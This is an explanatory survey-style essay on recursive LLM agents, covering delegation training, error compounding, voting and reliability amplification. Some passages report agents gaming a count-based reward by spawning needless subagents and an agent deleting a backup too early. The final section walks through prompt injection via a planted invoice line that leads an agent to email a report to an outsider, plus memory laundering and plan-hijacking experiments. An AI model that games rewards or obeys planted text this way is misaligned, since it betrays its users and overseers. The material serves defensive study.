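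On CodeQA, Zhang and colleagues had found the reverse for both models, with sub-calls helping GPT-5 and hurting Qwen3-Coder. Each group used 50 tasks, so a four-point difference is two tasks. The two groups ran nearly the same experiment and found effects in opposite directions, so small differences between depths deserve little weight. GPT-5's steady improvement on OOLONG-Pairs is more convincing, although that benchmark has only 20 questions.

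Alizadeh and colleagues also tried using the extra computation differently, by having the model write eight programs without sub-calls for the same question. They chose among the results based on how well they agreed, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. GPT-5 reached 74.1% on CodeQA this way. This took eight runs, but they ran in parallel, so the wait was not much longer than for one.

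### Training a model to delegate

The models in those experiments used recursion by following instructions in a prompt. In May 2026 Gandhi and colleagues published Recursive Agent Optimization, a method that trains one model to act as both parent and child. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

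Each attempt produces a tree of agents. The method scores every agent on its own assignment, then compares that score with the average root score from other attempts at the same task. Because subagents can far outnumber roots, the method gives each depth equal total weight. On medium crafting tasks, the full method reached 89% success after 100 training steps. Success fell to 75% without the weighting, to 79% when every subagent received the root's score instead of its own, and to 61% when both changes were made.

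The table compares recursive agents with single agents, both trained with reinforcement learning. The tests were the crafting game, OOLONG-Real (questions about long game transcripts) and DeepDive (research questions that need web searches). Times are averages over tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for OOLONG-Real, both scored above zero.

| Tasks | Single agent | Recursive agent | Time, single | Time, recursive |
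|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 6.6 s | 8.8 s |
| Crafting, medium | 87% | 98% | 38.1 s | 20.9 s |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| OOLONG-Real (average score) | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

Both crafting agents had trained only on medium tasks. The context window in these tests was large enough for the whole job, so a lack of space does not explain the single agent's 20% success rate on hard tasks. Gandhi and colleagues also gave the single agent 25 tries and counted any success, but this did not close the gap with the recursive agent. The single agent solved 48% of the hard tasks and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent.

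On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent took 694 steps compared with the single agent's 252, but it finished in less than half the time because it could make several ingredients at once. In the crafting game, 83.9% of its delegations ran concurrently. On DeepDive, only 1.6% did, because each search depended on the answer to the previous one. The recursive agent took about 18 times as long as the single agent on DeepDive and used 561,400 tokens per question, compared with 19,900.

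The 18-fold figure covers only questions that both agents solved, which the single agent typically finished in about five steps. It shows how much recursion can waste on a question that does not need it, but not how much the recursive agent used on the questions that only it answered.

Using more agents can reduce the total number of tokens processed. On hard crafting tasks, the single agent processed 8.6 million tokens and the recursive agent 1.2 million, because a single agent has to process its growing history again at every step. In practice, caching removes much of this difference by letting the software reuse earlier processing.

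### Rewarding children's success

An untrained model may delegate too rarely to learn anything about delegation. Gandhi and colleagues therefore include an optional bonus for handing out subtasks that subagents complete. An agent with task X receives the reward

R(X) = s(X) + λ × (1/|C|) × Σ s(c).

Here s(X) is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1. C is the set of subagents it started directly, |C| is their number, and the sum adds up their success scores. The constant λ scales the bonus, which is zero if the agent started no subagents.

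Take λ = 0.4, and suppose an agent completes its task and three of its four subagents succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3. A simpler formula would pay for the number of successful subagents, which gives 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. Now let the agent start ten more subagents on trivial subtasks, all of which succeed:

| Case | Paid by success rate | Paid by number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Own task done, 3 of 4 subagents succeed | 1.30 | 2.2 |
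| The same, plus 10 trivial successes | 1.37 | 6.2 |
| Own task failed, 10 trivial successes only | 0.40 | 4.0 |

Under the second formula, an agent that fails its task but starts ten needless subagents earns more than an agent that succeeds with three useful ones.

Gandhi and colleagues trained crafting agents with each reward formula for 50 steps. The agent rewarded by number launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Its training slowed, and its success rate collapsed after step 40. Training stayed stable when the agent was rewarded by success rate. The reward alone led the first agent to create the extra subagents, without any request from an attacker or careless user.

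A bonus based on subagents' success rate can never exceed λ, so an agent gains no more from delegating ten trivial subtasks than from delegating one, but one is still enough to get the full bonus. To encourage better choices of subtask, Lyu and colleagues tried a different reward, which credits a delegation only if the whole task succeeds, in proportion to the share of the tree's lowest-level agents that work under it. As part of their own training method, this reward raised average success from 60.3% to 65.1% in a game that requires coordination and made almost no difference in crafting. Adding only this reward to Recursive Agent Optimization did not help in either setting.

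The bonus also did not contribute to the 88% result. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero for the main crafting and DeepDive experiments because the model already delegated enough to learn from. They used 0.4 only for OOLONG-Real.

### What would reconcile the results

Training probably explains much of the contrast between Wang's results and those of Gandhi and colleagues. When Lyu and colleagues let an untrained four-billion-parameter model delegate, its average success rate in the crafting game rose only from 23.1% to 26.4%, and its success rate fell on the easiest tasks. Training the same model with Recursive Agent Optimization raised the average to 68.9%, while the better of two single-agent training methods reached 33.1%.

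Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab ran a more direct test in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026). They joined long-document tasks into chains of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. They used RLM-27B, which they had trained as a recursive language model to solve such tasks individually, and its predecessor, Qwen3.8-27B. A model could work through the whole chain itself, or solve one task and pass the rest to a copy. The table gives the percentage of chains that each model completed.

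| Model | No instruction to pass tasks on | Hint in the prompt | Trained to pass tasks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM-27B | 55.2 | 47.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 |

A hint made both models worse. Training then helped RLM-27B a great deal but made Qwen3.8-27B even worse, probably because RLM-27B solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B only 57.7%. The researchers had picked tasks on which the two models differed in this way. Learning to delegate helps little if the copies cannot do the work they are given. The inequality that Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derived leads to the same expectation.

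The structure of the task also limits how much depth can help. On OOLONG-Real, Gandhi and colleagues allowed two levels of subagents, but nearly all successful runs used only one. Once an agent has split a transcript into pieces, it has no reason to split them again. Wang's OOLONG tasks require similar counting, so a second level would have helped little even without the formatting errors. In a hard crafting task, by contrast, ingredients themselves need ingredients, and successful agents went up to ten levels deep.

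Part of the difference in speed comes from whether sub-calls run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues' software ran them one after another, and Wang, who built on it, describes long serial loops of calls. Running the calls in parallel would speed up tasks with independent parts, but it would not reduce the number of tokens and would do little to speed up a chain of questions like those in DeepDive.

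A more informative experiment than any of these would run one trained model with depth limits of 1, 2 and 3 on the same tasks, some with independent parts and some without. This would isolate what a second level adds for a trained agent, which neither Wang's experiment nor Gandhi and colleagues' does. Wang varied the depth without training the models, and Gandhi and colleagues trained them but compared recursive agents with single ones.

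The supplier report seems to need at most one level of recursion. The agent could have eleven subagents read one invoice each in parallel, but it can't compute the totals until it has every amount. Even one level may be unnecessary. When Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by finding one email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

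## How errors arise and compound in a plan tree

An agent can deliver a wrong supplier report in two ways. It may choose subgoals that don't achieve the goal even when all of them are completed, which is a decomposition error. Or it may fail at a subgoal, for example by reading €1,280 on an invoice as €1,820, which is an execution error.

The two errors need different checks. Comparing a result with its subgoal can expose the misread amount but not a decomposition error, because in a decomposition error every result matches its subgoal and the list of subgoals is wrong.

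The same fault can also be classified differently at different levels of the tree. When the agent misses the two suppliers that use web portals, all three steps under "gather the invoices" succeed, so at that level the fault is a decomposition error. One level up, "gather the invoices" is a subgoal that failed. Someone checking at the root would notice the fault only if they knew which suppliers to expect.

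### Three blocks and two subgoals

Even a complete list of correct subgoals can fail if the subgoals interfere with each other. The standard example, from the early 1970s, is the Sussman anomaly, named after the MIT researcher Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B is by itself on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

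A planner naturally splits this into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". Both are necessary, and together they describe the finished tower. But a planner that completes one before starting the other gets stuck whichever it chooses:

| | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" |
|---|---|---|
| Moves for this subgoal | C to the table, then A onto B | B onto C |
| Position afterwards | A on B, with C on the table | B on C, with C still on A |
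| What the other subgoal needs | B must go onto C, so A has to come off B | A must go onto B, so B has to come off C |
| Result | The planner undoes "A on B" | The planner undoes "B on C" |

The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move works toward the subgoal "A on B" by clearing A, the second achieves "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". A planner can find this sequence only by switching between the subgoals, which many planners of the early 1970s could not do.

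In 1987 Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals by how they interact. Subgoals are independent if work on one never affects another, as when an agent reads eleven separate invoices. They are serialisable if the agent can achieve them in some order without undoing any. Converting the euro amount and reconciling the totals are serialisable because the agent can convert first and then reconcile. Subgoals are non-serialisable if no such order exists, as with the two block subgoals when the planner pursues each one directly.

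A different list of subgoals for the same blocks can remove the problem. If the planner adds "C on the table" and achieves it first, it can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything.

A current language model can easily solve this puzzle when given the whole puzzle at once. The risk returns when an agent assigns each subgoal to a separate subagent that receives only that subgoal. Running subagents in parallel adds another risk because it ignores the order in which serialisable subgoals must be completed. If one subagent reconciles the totals while another is still converting the euros, the first may do its own job perfectly and still report a total in mixed currencies.

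### The arithmetic of a 40-node tree

Execution errors are easier to put into numbers. Take a plan tree with branching factor 3 and depth 3. It has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes, counting the root. Suppose the agent handles each node correctly 99% of the time, errors at different nodes are independent, and one error anywhere spoils the result. The chance that everything succeeds is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So an agent that is 99% reliable at each node fails at the whole task one time in three.

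Now add a checker after each node. It catches 90% of errors, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry. A node then ends in error in two cases. The checker may miss the original error, with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Or it may catch the error and the retry may fail too, with probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009. The total is 0.00109, and

(1 − 0.00109)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The same calculation for other depths shows how quickly the tree outgrows a fixed level of reliability:

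| Depth | Nodes | All succeed, no checker | All succeed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 88% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 67% |

With the checker, a tree of depth 5 is about as reliable as a tree of depth 3 without it, because the checker cuts the error rate at each node by a factor of about nine and two more levels multiply the number of nodes by about nine. A better checker therefore lets the agent plan a little deeper, but reliability still falls as depth increases.

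The model requires every subgoal to succeed, whereas ADaPT also allows alternatives. If an agent can get an invoice by either of two routes, and each independently works 99% of the time, both fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Shared causes

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that when n agents work on separate subtasks without a checker, the chance of failure is at most n times that of one agent. For 40 nodes at 1% each, this limit is 40%, compared with the 33% calculated above. The theorem assumes independent errors, but this limit holds whether or not they are independent, whereas the 33% calculation requires independence.

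Shared causes of error can even make the tree look better. If all 40 nodes always failed together, the whole task would succeed 99% of the time. But shared causes weaken the checker and the retry, whose value depends on their errors having different causes from the errors they are meant to repair.

Suppose the user wants the report for March of this year, and the agent takes it to mean March of last year. This error is at the root, so it affects all 39 nodes below. Each of them can still achieve its own subgoal, and a checker that compares each result with that subgoal will approve all 39. An error at depth 1 affects 12 nodes below it, one at depth 2 affects three, and one at the bottom affects none. A 1% error rate therefore does far more damage near the root, although the formula gives every node equal weight.

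The checker may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, especially if both are copies of the same model. Suppose one error in five comes from a shared blind spot, so the checker never catches it. If the checker still catches 90% of the other errors, the error rate per node rises from 0.109% to about 0.29%, and the chance that all 40 nodes succeed falls from 96% to 89%.

Better models may not fix this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that when agents read one another's answers, groups of large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost no errors, while small models stay more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive justifications, which lead other agents to defer to them. Hiding the original reasoning from the checker would prevent deference, but two copies of a model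 could still make the same mistake independently.

### Where long tasks break down

The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant, and tests on real agents suggest that it often does not. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks whose length they could control. They measured length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions do not make a task longer. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting unavoidable steps or joining several tasks into one.

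They tested versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs. Success rates held steady or declined slowly on the shorter tasks, then dropped sharply as tasks got longer. The drop came at very short task lengths for websites and at longer ones for databases and operating systems. After the drop, the models' scores in those three areas converged at a low level.

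If the error rate were constant, the curve would fall fastest over the first few steps and then flatten. Instead, it plateaus before dropping, which suggests that agents can repair mistakes while a task is short, or that mistakes become more likely as it goes on. The evidence is only suggestive, because the number of actions added by each extension varied between areas.

Wang and colleagues had a language model sort failed runs into seven categories by cause. About 72.5% fell into four categories that arise while the agent works: bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, and earlier errors carried forward. The remaining 27.5% involved lost information, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. These shares pool tasks of all lengths. On 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with a person's, scoring 0.84 out of a maximum of 1 after correcting for chance. Two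 human experts agreed less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat blurred.

Wang and colleagues single out mistakes in planning subgoals because these come early and many later actions depend on them. In one of their examples, an agent moves a database and deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. If the transfer then fails, no later step can restore the data. In another, an agent builds an intermediate table without excluding deleted records, and every later analysis that uses the table gives inflated figures. Someone looking at the final figures would see several wrong results with no obvious connection between them. Qi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in multi-agent systems, where a local error can pass through so many exchanges that it becomes hard to trace.

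### Models that learn from their own mistakes, badly

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether errors make further errors more likely. They removed planning from the task. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

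If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If accuracy per step stays constant, the chance of finishing without an error falls to about 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible. In practice, the models did much worse than their accuracy on the first step would predict. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, yet the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

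Part of the decline could have come from the growing length of the text. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with their own, some deliberately wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn during training to continue text in the way it has gone so far, and a history full of mistakes apparently makes further mistakes more likely.

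Self-conditioning affected larger models too, but not "thinking" models, which have learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 did equally well whether the history was right or entirely wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Since many current agents use thinking models, self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem now than it was for the ordinary models in this study.

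It may still explain some failures on practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed published records of failed runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. Typically the agent kept repeating a failed approach. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and an agent can also loop for other reasons.

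Thinking also doesn't fix errors carried over from earlier turns. The experiment scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a model can score perfectly and still finish with the wrong sum. In the supplier report, a thinking model that has misread one invoice may do every later calculation correctly, and the total will still be off by €540.

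Asking the models to recheck their totals at every turn helped little. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. Showing the models only their most recent turns worked better, because they saw fewer of their old mistakes. A subagent that starts with a fresh context is also protected from earlier mistakes, but not from a wrong number in its assignment.

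### Whether more agents amplify errors

Dividing work among agents keeps each context clean, but somebody then has to combine the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several:

- *Independent* agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* group, one agent assigns the work and reviews the results, much like a parent with one layer of subagents.
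- *Decentralised* agents debate with one another.
- A *hybrid* group combines a central agent with direct exchanges between the others.

The comparison covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Each arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a group had less than an agent working alone.

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups only 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues define these figures as a "trace-level" factor, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents failed 53% of the time on average and even 4.4 times that would exceed 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* nevertheless sets them beside its own limit on failure probabilities.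 The table shows the trace-level factor next to the average success rates, and its third column gives each arrangement's failure rate divided by that of the single agent.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Relative failure rate | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
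| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the relative failure rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what these averages give. By either estimate, the effect on results is far smaller than the headline figure. In their statistical model, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance by itself after controlling for the other measures of coordination.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, centralised groups raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a crafting game in which each step depends on the last, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents reached only 17%. In the PlanCraft logs, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised group had one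 agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. The group did worse because two of these three subgoals were unnecessary and coordinating them used up the budget. The loss might be smaller with a larger budget.

The central agent's review did reduce some kinds of mistake. Agents failed to use information they had already established at a rate of 8.3% in centralised groups and 24.1% when working independently. Rounding and conversion errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%, and rose to 26.4% in hybrid groups, where agents passed rounded figures to one another. For the supplier report, this suggests that subagents should return exact amounts and leave any rounding to the end.

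### A million steps without an error

*LEAD* (2026) describes the most extreme way to keep earlier mistakes out of a model's context, which is to give each call a single step. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. This prevents it from imitating earlier mistakes, but without the history it cannot check whether the position it receives is already wrong.

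*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) made this approach reliable by adding a vote at every step. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system, called MAKER, made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not use extended thinking.

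For every step, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 99.9%, close to the accuracy that the model showed on its shorter answers, a small increase in k makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
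|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without a mistake. It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

The calculation again assumes independent errors. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 steps twice and found no step that went wrong both times. That is weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would produce only 0.01 such steps on average. In the full run, independent errors should have made the first two votes both wrong on at most one or two steps, but the researchers found many more when they kept overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the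 excess.

One step needed 18 votes. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Sample answers show the model reading the list from the wrong end and taking disk 14 for the top disk. Two wrong candidates proposed the same illegal move and differed only in how they wrote down the resulting position. MAKER compared the move and the position together, so it counted votes for the two candidates separately. The correct answer eventually won, but separate calls had clearly made the same mistake for the same reason.

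Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped very little in their running-total task. This is compatible with the MAKER result because their votes were all based on the same growing history, including any errors in it, while each MAKER call started afresh from the position that the previous vote had settled. Voting works best when the votes share few sources of error besides the question itself.

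Meyerson and colleagues also removed the hardest part of planning by including a correct strategy for the puzzle in every call, so the system could make execution errors but no decomposition errors. Each answer also had to cover few steps, because the number of votes needed, and with it the cost, grows exponentially with the number of steps per answer. If a model is right 99% of the time per step, a 100-step answer is fully correct only 37% of the time, and wrong answers rarely match each other.

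In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the model did plan. Some agents split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and proposed how to combine the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system repeated this to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. Voting can therefore improve a decomposition as well as a step, at least in arithmetic, where a model can tell a valid split from an invalid one.

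### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the general problem in 2016. He was interested in building a strong agent by combining many weaker ones, a process he calls capability amplification. As in the 40-node tree, the combination is more capable than its parts but also more likely to contain a failure, and each repetition of the process makes failure more likely still. He therefore proposed a second process, reliability amplification, to reduce the failure rate.

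In his definition, an agent behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it is an adversary that behaves badly. He aims to build a system of similar ability whose chance of behaving badly, δ, is much smaller than ε. He suggests drawing three agents, letting them discuss the problem, and having each propose an action. Each agent then approves any number of the proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

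If all three agents are good, the action is good. Two or more are bad with a probability of only about 3ε², and in that case the method fails. Exactly one is bad with a probability of about 3ε, so the method's value depends on this case. Choosing at random would select the bad proposal a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to ε, so the method helps only if the good agents reject the bad proposal more often than chance would. With ε = 1%, if the bad proposal is chosen one time in ten instead of one in three, the overall failure rate falls from about 1% to 0.3%.

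In the best case, the two good agents always prevail, and each node fails at a rate of only 3ε². Across all 40 nodes, the total failure rate is roughly 40 × 3ε² = 120ε². The tree is then more reliable than a single agent only if 120ε² < ε, so ε must be below 1/120, or about 0.8%.

| Failure rate of one agent | 40 nodes, one agent each | 40 nodes, three agents each (best case) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 1.2% |
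| 0.1% | 4% | 0.012% |

Reliability thus has to start fairly high. If the error rate is below the threshold, a designer can alternate the two processes and gain both ability and reliability. Above the threshold, each round loses a little reliability even in the best case.

Christiano notes several conditions that ordinary backup computers meet more easily than agents do. One is that the task has a single right answer, which lets the computers vote. Suppose a task instead has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If the agents cannot recognise one another's good answers, a vote will rarely produce a majority, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Drafting a report has this problem because three good drafts will all differ.

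A series of decisions is harder still, because an action may make sense only as part of the plan behind it. One agent might plan to collect invoices from the mailbox and the portals, and another to export them from the accounting system. If the agents vote separately on each subgoal, they may combine the start of one plan with the end of the other. If they adopt one agent's plan, the result depends on that agent alone. Christiano says the agents have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

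The agents also need similar abilities. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could propose actions whose harm they fail to see, or sway the choice between two good proposals. And discussion takes time away from the task.

### What repetition cannot repair

Under Christiano's definition, the risk comes from which agent is drawn, not from the question. A good agent is good on every input, so drawing another agent helps. But language models often fail because certain inputs mislead nearly every copy, and voting on those inputs makes a wrong answer more likely. If a model is right only 40% of the time and there is a single competing wrong answer, MAKER's rule with k = 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time.

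The supplier report offers examples of both kinds:

| Fault | What three copies would probably return | Does a vote help? |
|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads a digit by chance | Two correct amounts and one wrong one | Yes |
| The model takes "1.280 EUR", in European notation, for one euro and 28 cents | The same wrong amount three times | No, and the agreement looks reassuring |
| The plan leaves out the web portals | Three correct totals for nine invoices | Only if the copies also plan separately and compare their plans |
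| The user's request is ambiguous about the year | Three reports for whichever year the parent chose | No, because the parent has already settled the question |

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the voters have less in common. That may help with the misread amount, but it wouldn't help with the missing portals if every voter received the same list of nine invoices.

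Comparing the invoice with the company's supplier list once is more useful against that fault than adding any number of votes, because the list did not come from the agent's plan. An attacker who plants text in an invoice benefits from the same weakness, since every copy of the agent that opens the file reads that text.

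## How injected text becomes a subgoal

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the eleven invoices in the supplier example and included a requirement to send a copy of the finished report to an outside address. The user never asked for this, but the agent may still do it because, by the time it sends the report, the attacker's requirement has become an ordinary item in the agent's own plan.

### From an invoice to an assignment

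The sentence gets there in four steps:

1. A subagent assigned to extract the amounts opens the invoice and reads all of it, including the planted sentence.
2. The subagent returns a summary to the planner. It gives the amount and the due date, and adds that the supplier requires a copy of the report.
3. The planner revises its remaining subgoals, and "send the report" now covers the finance team and the outside address.
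4. The planner starts another subagent to send the report and names both recipients in the assignment.

The record of where the requirement came from gets thinner each time:

| Component | What it sees | What it can tell about the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting subagent | The whole invoice | The sentence is in a file from outside the company |
| Planner, reading the summary | An amount, a due date and a requirement | A subagent reported the requirement |
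| Planner, returning to its plan later | Its own list of subgoals | The outside address is part of the plan |
| Sending subagent | An assignment with two recipients | Its parent wrote the assignment |

The extracting subagent has the best chance of detecting the attack, because the injected sentence has nothing to do with its task of extracting amounts. Its summary places the request alongside genuine figures and drops the wording and surroundings that made it look out of place.

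The planner can't simply ignore whatever subagents bring back from files, because it learned about the web portals in the same way.

The sending subagent has almost no information with which to judge its subgoal, since it usually starts without the user's request. Claude Code's warning label on subagents' reports may help the planner at step 2, but it doesn't help at step 4, because the text there comes from the parent.

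A calculation with invented rates illustrates the effect. Suppose the extracting subagent passes on the planted request 10% of the time. If the planner and the sending subagent were equally wary, and all three decided independently, the attack would succeed in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If the planner instead accepts half of the requests that reach it and the sending subagent carries out 95% of its assignments, the attack succeeds in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 4.75% of cases, almost 50 times as often. Any drop in suspicion along the way makes the attack more likely to succeed.

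*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) contrasts attacks on planning with Prompt Infection, a 2024 attack in which a malicious prompt copies itself from one agent to the next. In a plan tree, injected text doesn't need to copy itself, because agents pass on its substance when they summarise and delegate as usual.

### What a summary removes

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of provenance in agents' long-term memory. Their agent reads untrusted material during one task, a language model condenses it into a short memory, and the agent retrieves that memory during a later task. They call a memory laundered if it presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user confirmed.

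Laundering rates ranged from 95.8% to 100% on cases based on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing prompt injection. The models that wrote the memories had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Laundering did not always lead to the harmful action. With the largest model, the attack succeeded in 49% of the AgentDojo cases and 93.3% of a set of synthetic ones. Adding a prompt-injection filter changed neither figure, probably because the summaries no longer contained suspicious wording.

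These rates may overstate the problem for better systems, because the models were small and their instructions asked for helpful memories without asking them to track sources. The rates also come from tests of memory rather than plan trees, but a subagent that condenses an invoice into a few lines is doing something much like writing a memory.

Xu and colleagues also state precisely what a system ought to preserve. Let q be a claim in a memory m, let supp(q) be the observations that support the claim, and let auth stand for authority. Then

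auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) },

unless the software has recorded a confirmation from the user for that specific action. In words, rewriting a claim must not give it more authority than its least trusted source has. The outside address in the supplier example rests on the invoice alone, so it should never count as an instruction from the user, however many agents have restated it. The software has to keep this record itself, outside the model's text, because an attacker can also plant a false statement that the user confirmed something.

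Few systems could apply such a rule across a whole plan tree. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but do little to connect these records between agents. Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on tool use among them to one cause, "principal trust inversion", where the principal is whoever the agent works for. In the supplier example, the agent gives a stranger's text the trust that belongs to the user.

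### Four ways to change a plan

Planted text can do more than add a recipient. The table separates four effects by what someone reviewing the run afterwards would notice.

| Effect on the plan | Supplier example | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the goal | The agent changes a supplier's bank details instead of preparing the report | The report never arrives |
| Adding a subgoal | The agent prepares the report and also sends a copy outside | The right report and one extra email |
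| Altering how a subgoal is specified | "Reconcile the totals" now means taking the attacker's figure as correct | The expected subgoals and a wrong total |
| Ending the plan early | The agent declares the invoices complete before opening one that would expose a false charge | A shorter run without any error |

The boundaries between these kinds of attack depend partly on how the planner words its subgoals. For example, an attack that sends a copy of a report to an outside recipient adds a subgoal if the planner lists that copy separately. If the planner instead adds the recipient to the existing subgoal "send the report", the attack alters that subgoal's specification and the tree keeps the same shape.

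### Misleading the planner before it plans

Wang's experiment, published in July 2026, showed a planner planted text before the planner had written anything. A planner, an executor and a critic, all running the same model, worked on four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan. The planted text looked like tool output and replaced the goal, reordered the priorities, supplied false facts or redefined the planner's role. The experiment covered nine models and 3,479 runs.

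An attack counts as a success here if the system's own critic labels the plan as drifted or unsafe, so an attack that gets past both the planner and the critic counts as a failure. Attacks on GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 68%, and Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the critic also flagged 52% of GPT-5's travel plans when there was no attack. A high success rate can therefore result from a strict critic as easily as from a planner that is vulnerable to injected text.

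Another of the paper's measures, which does not depend on the critic, compares the steps of two plans and gives 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Plans also vary between ordinary runs, so the useful figure is how much the score increases under attack. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Critic flags the attacked plan | Plan change without attack | Plan change under attack |
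|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Grok-3 | 41% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

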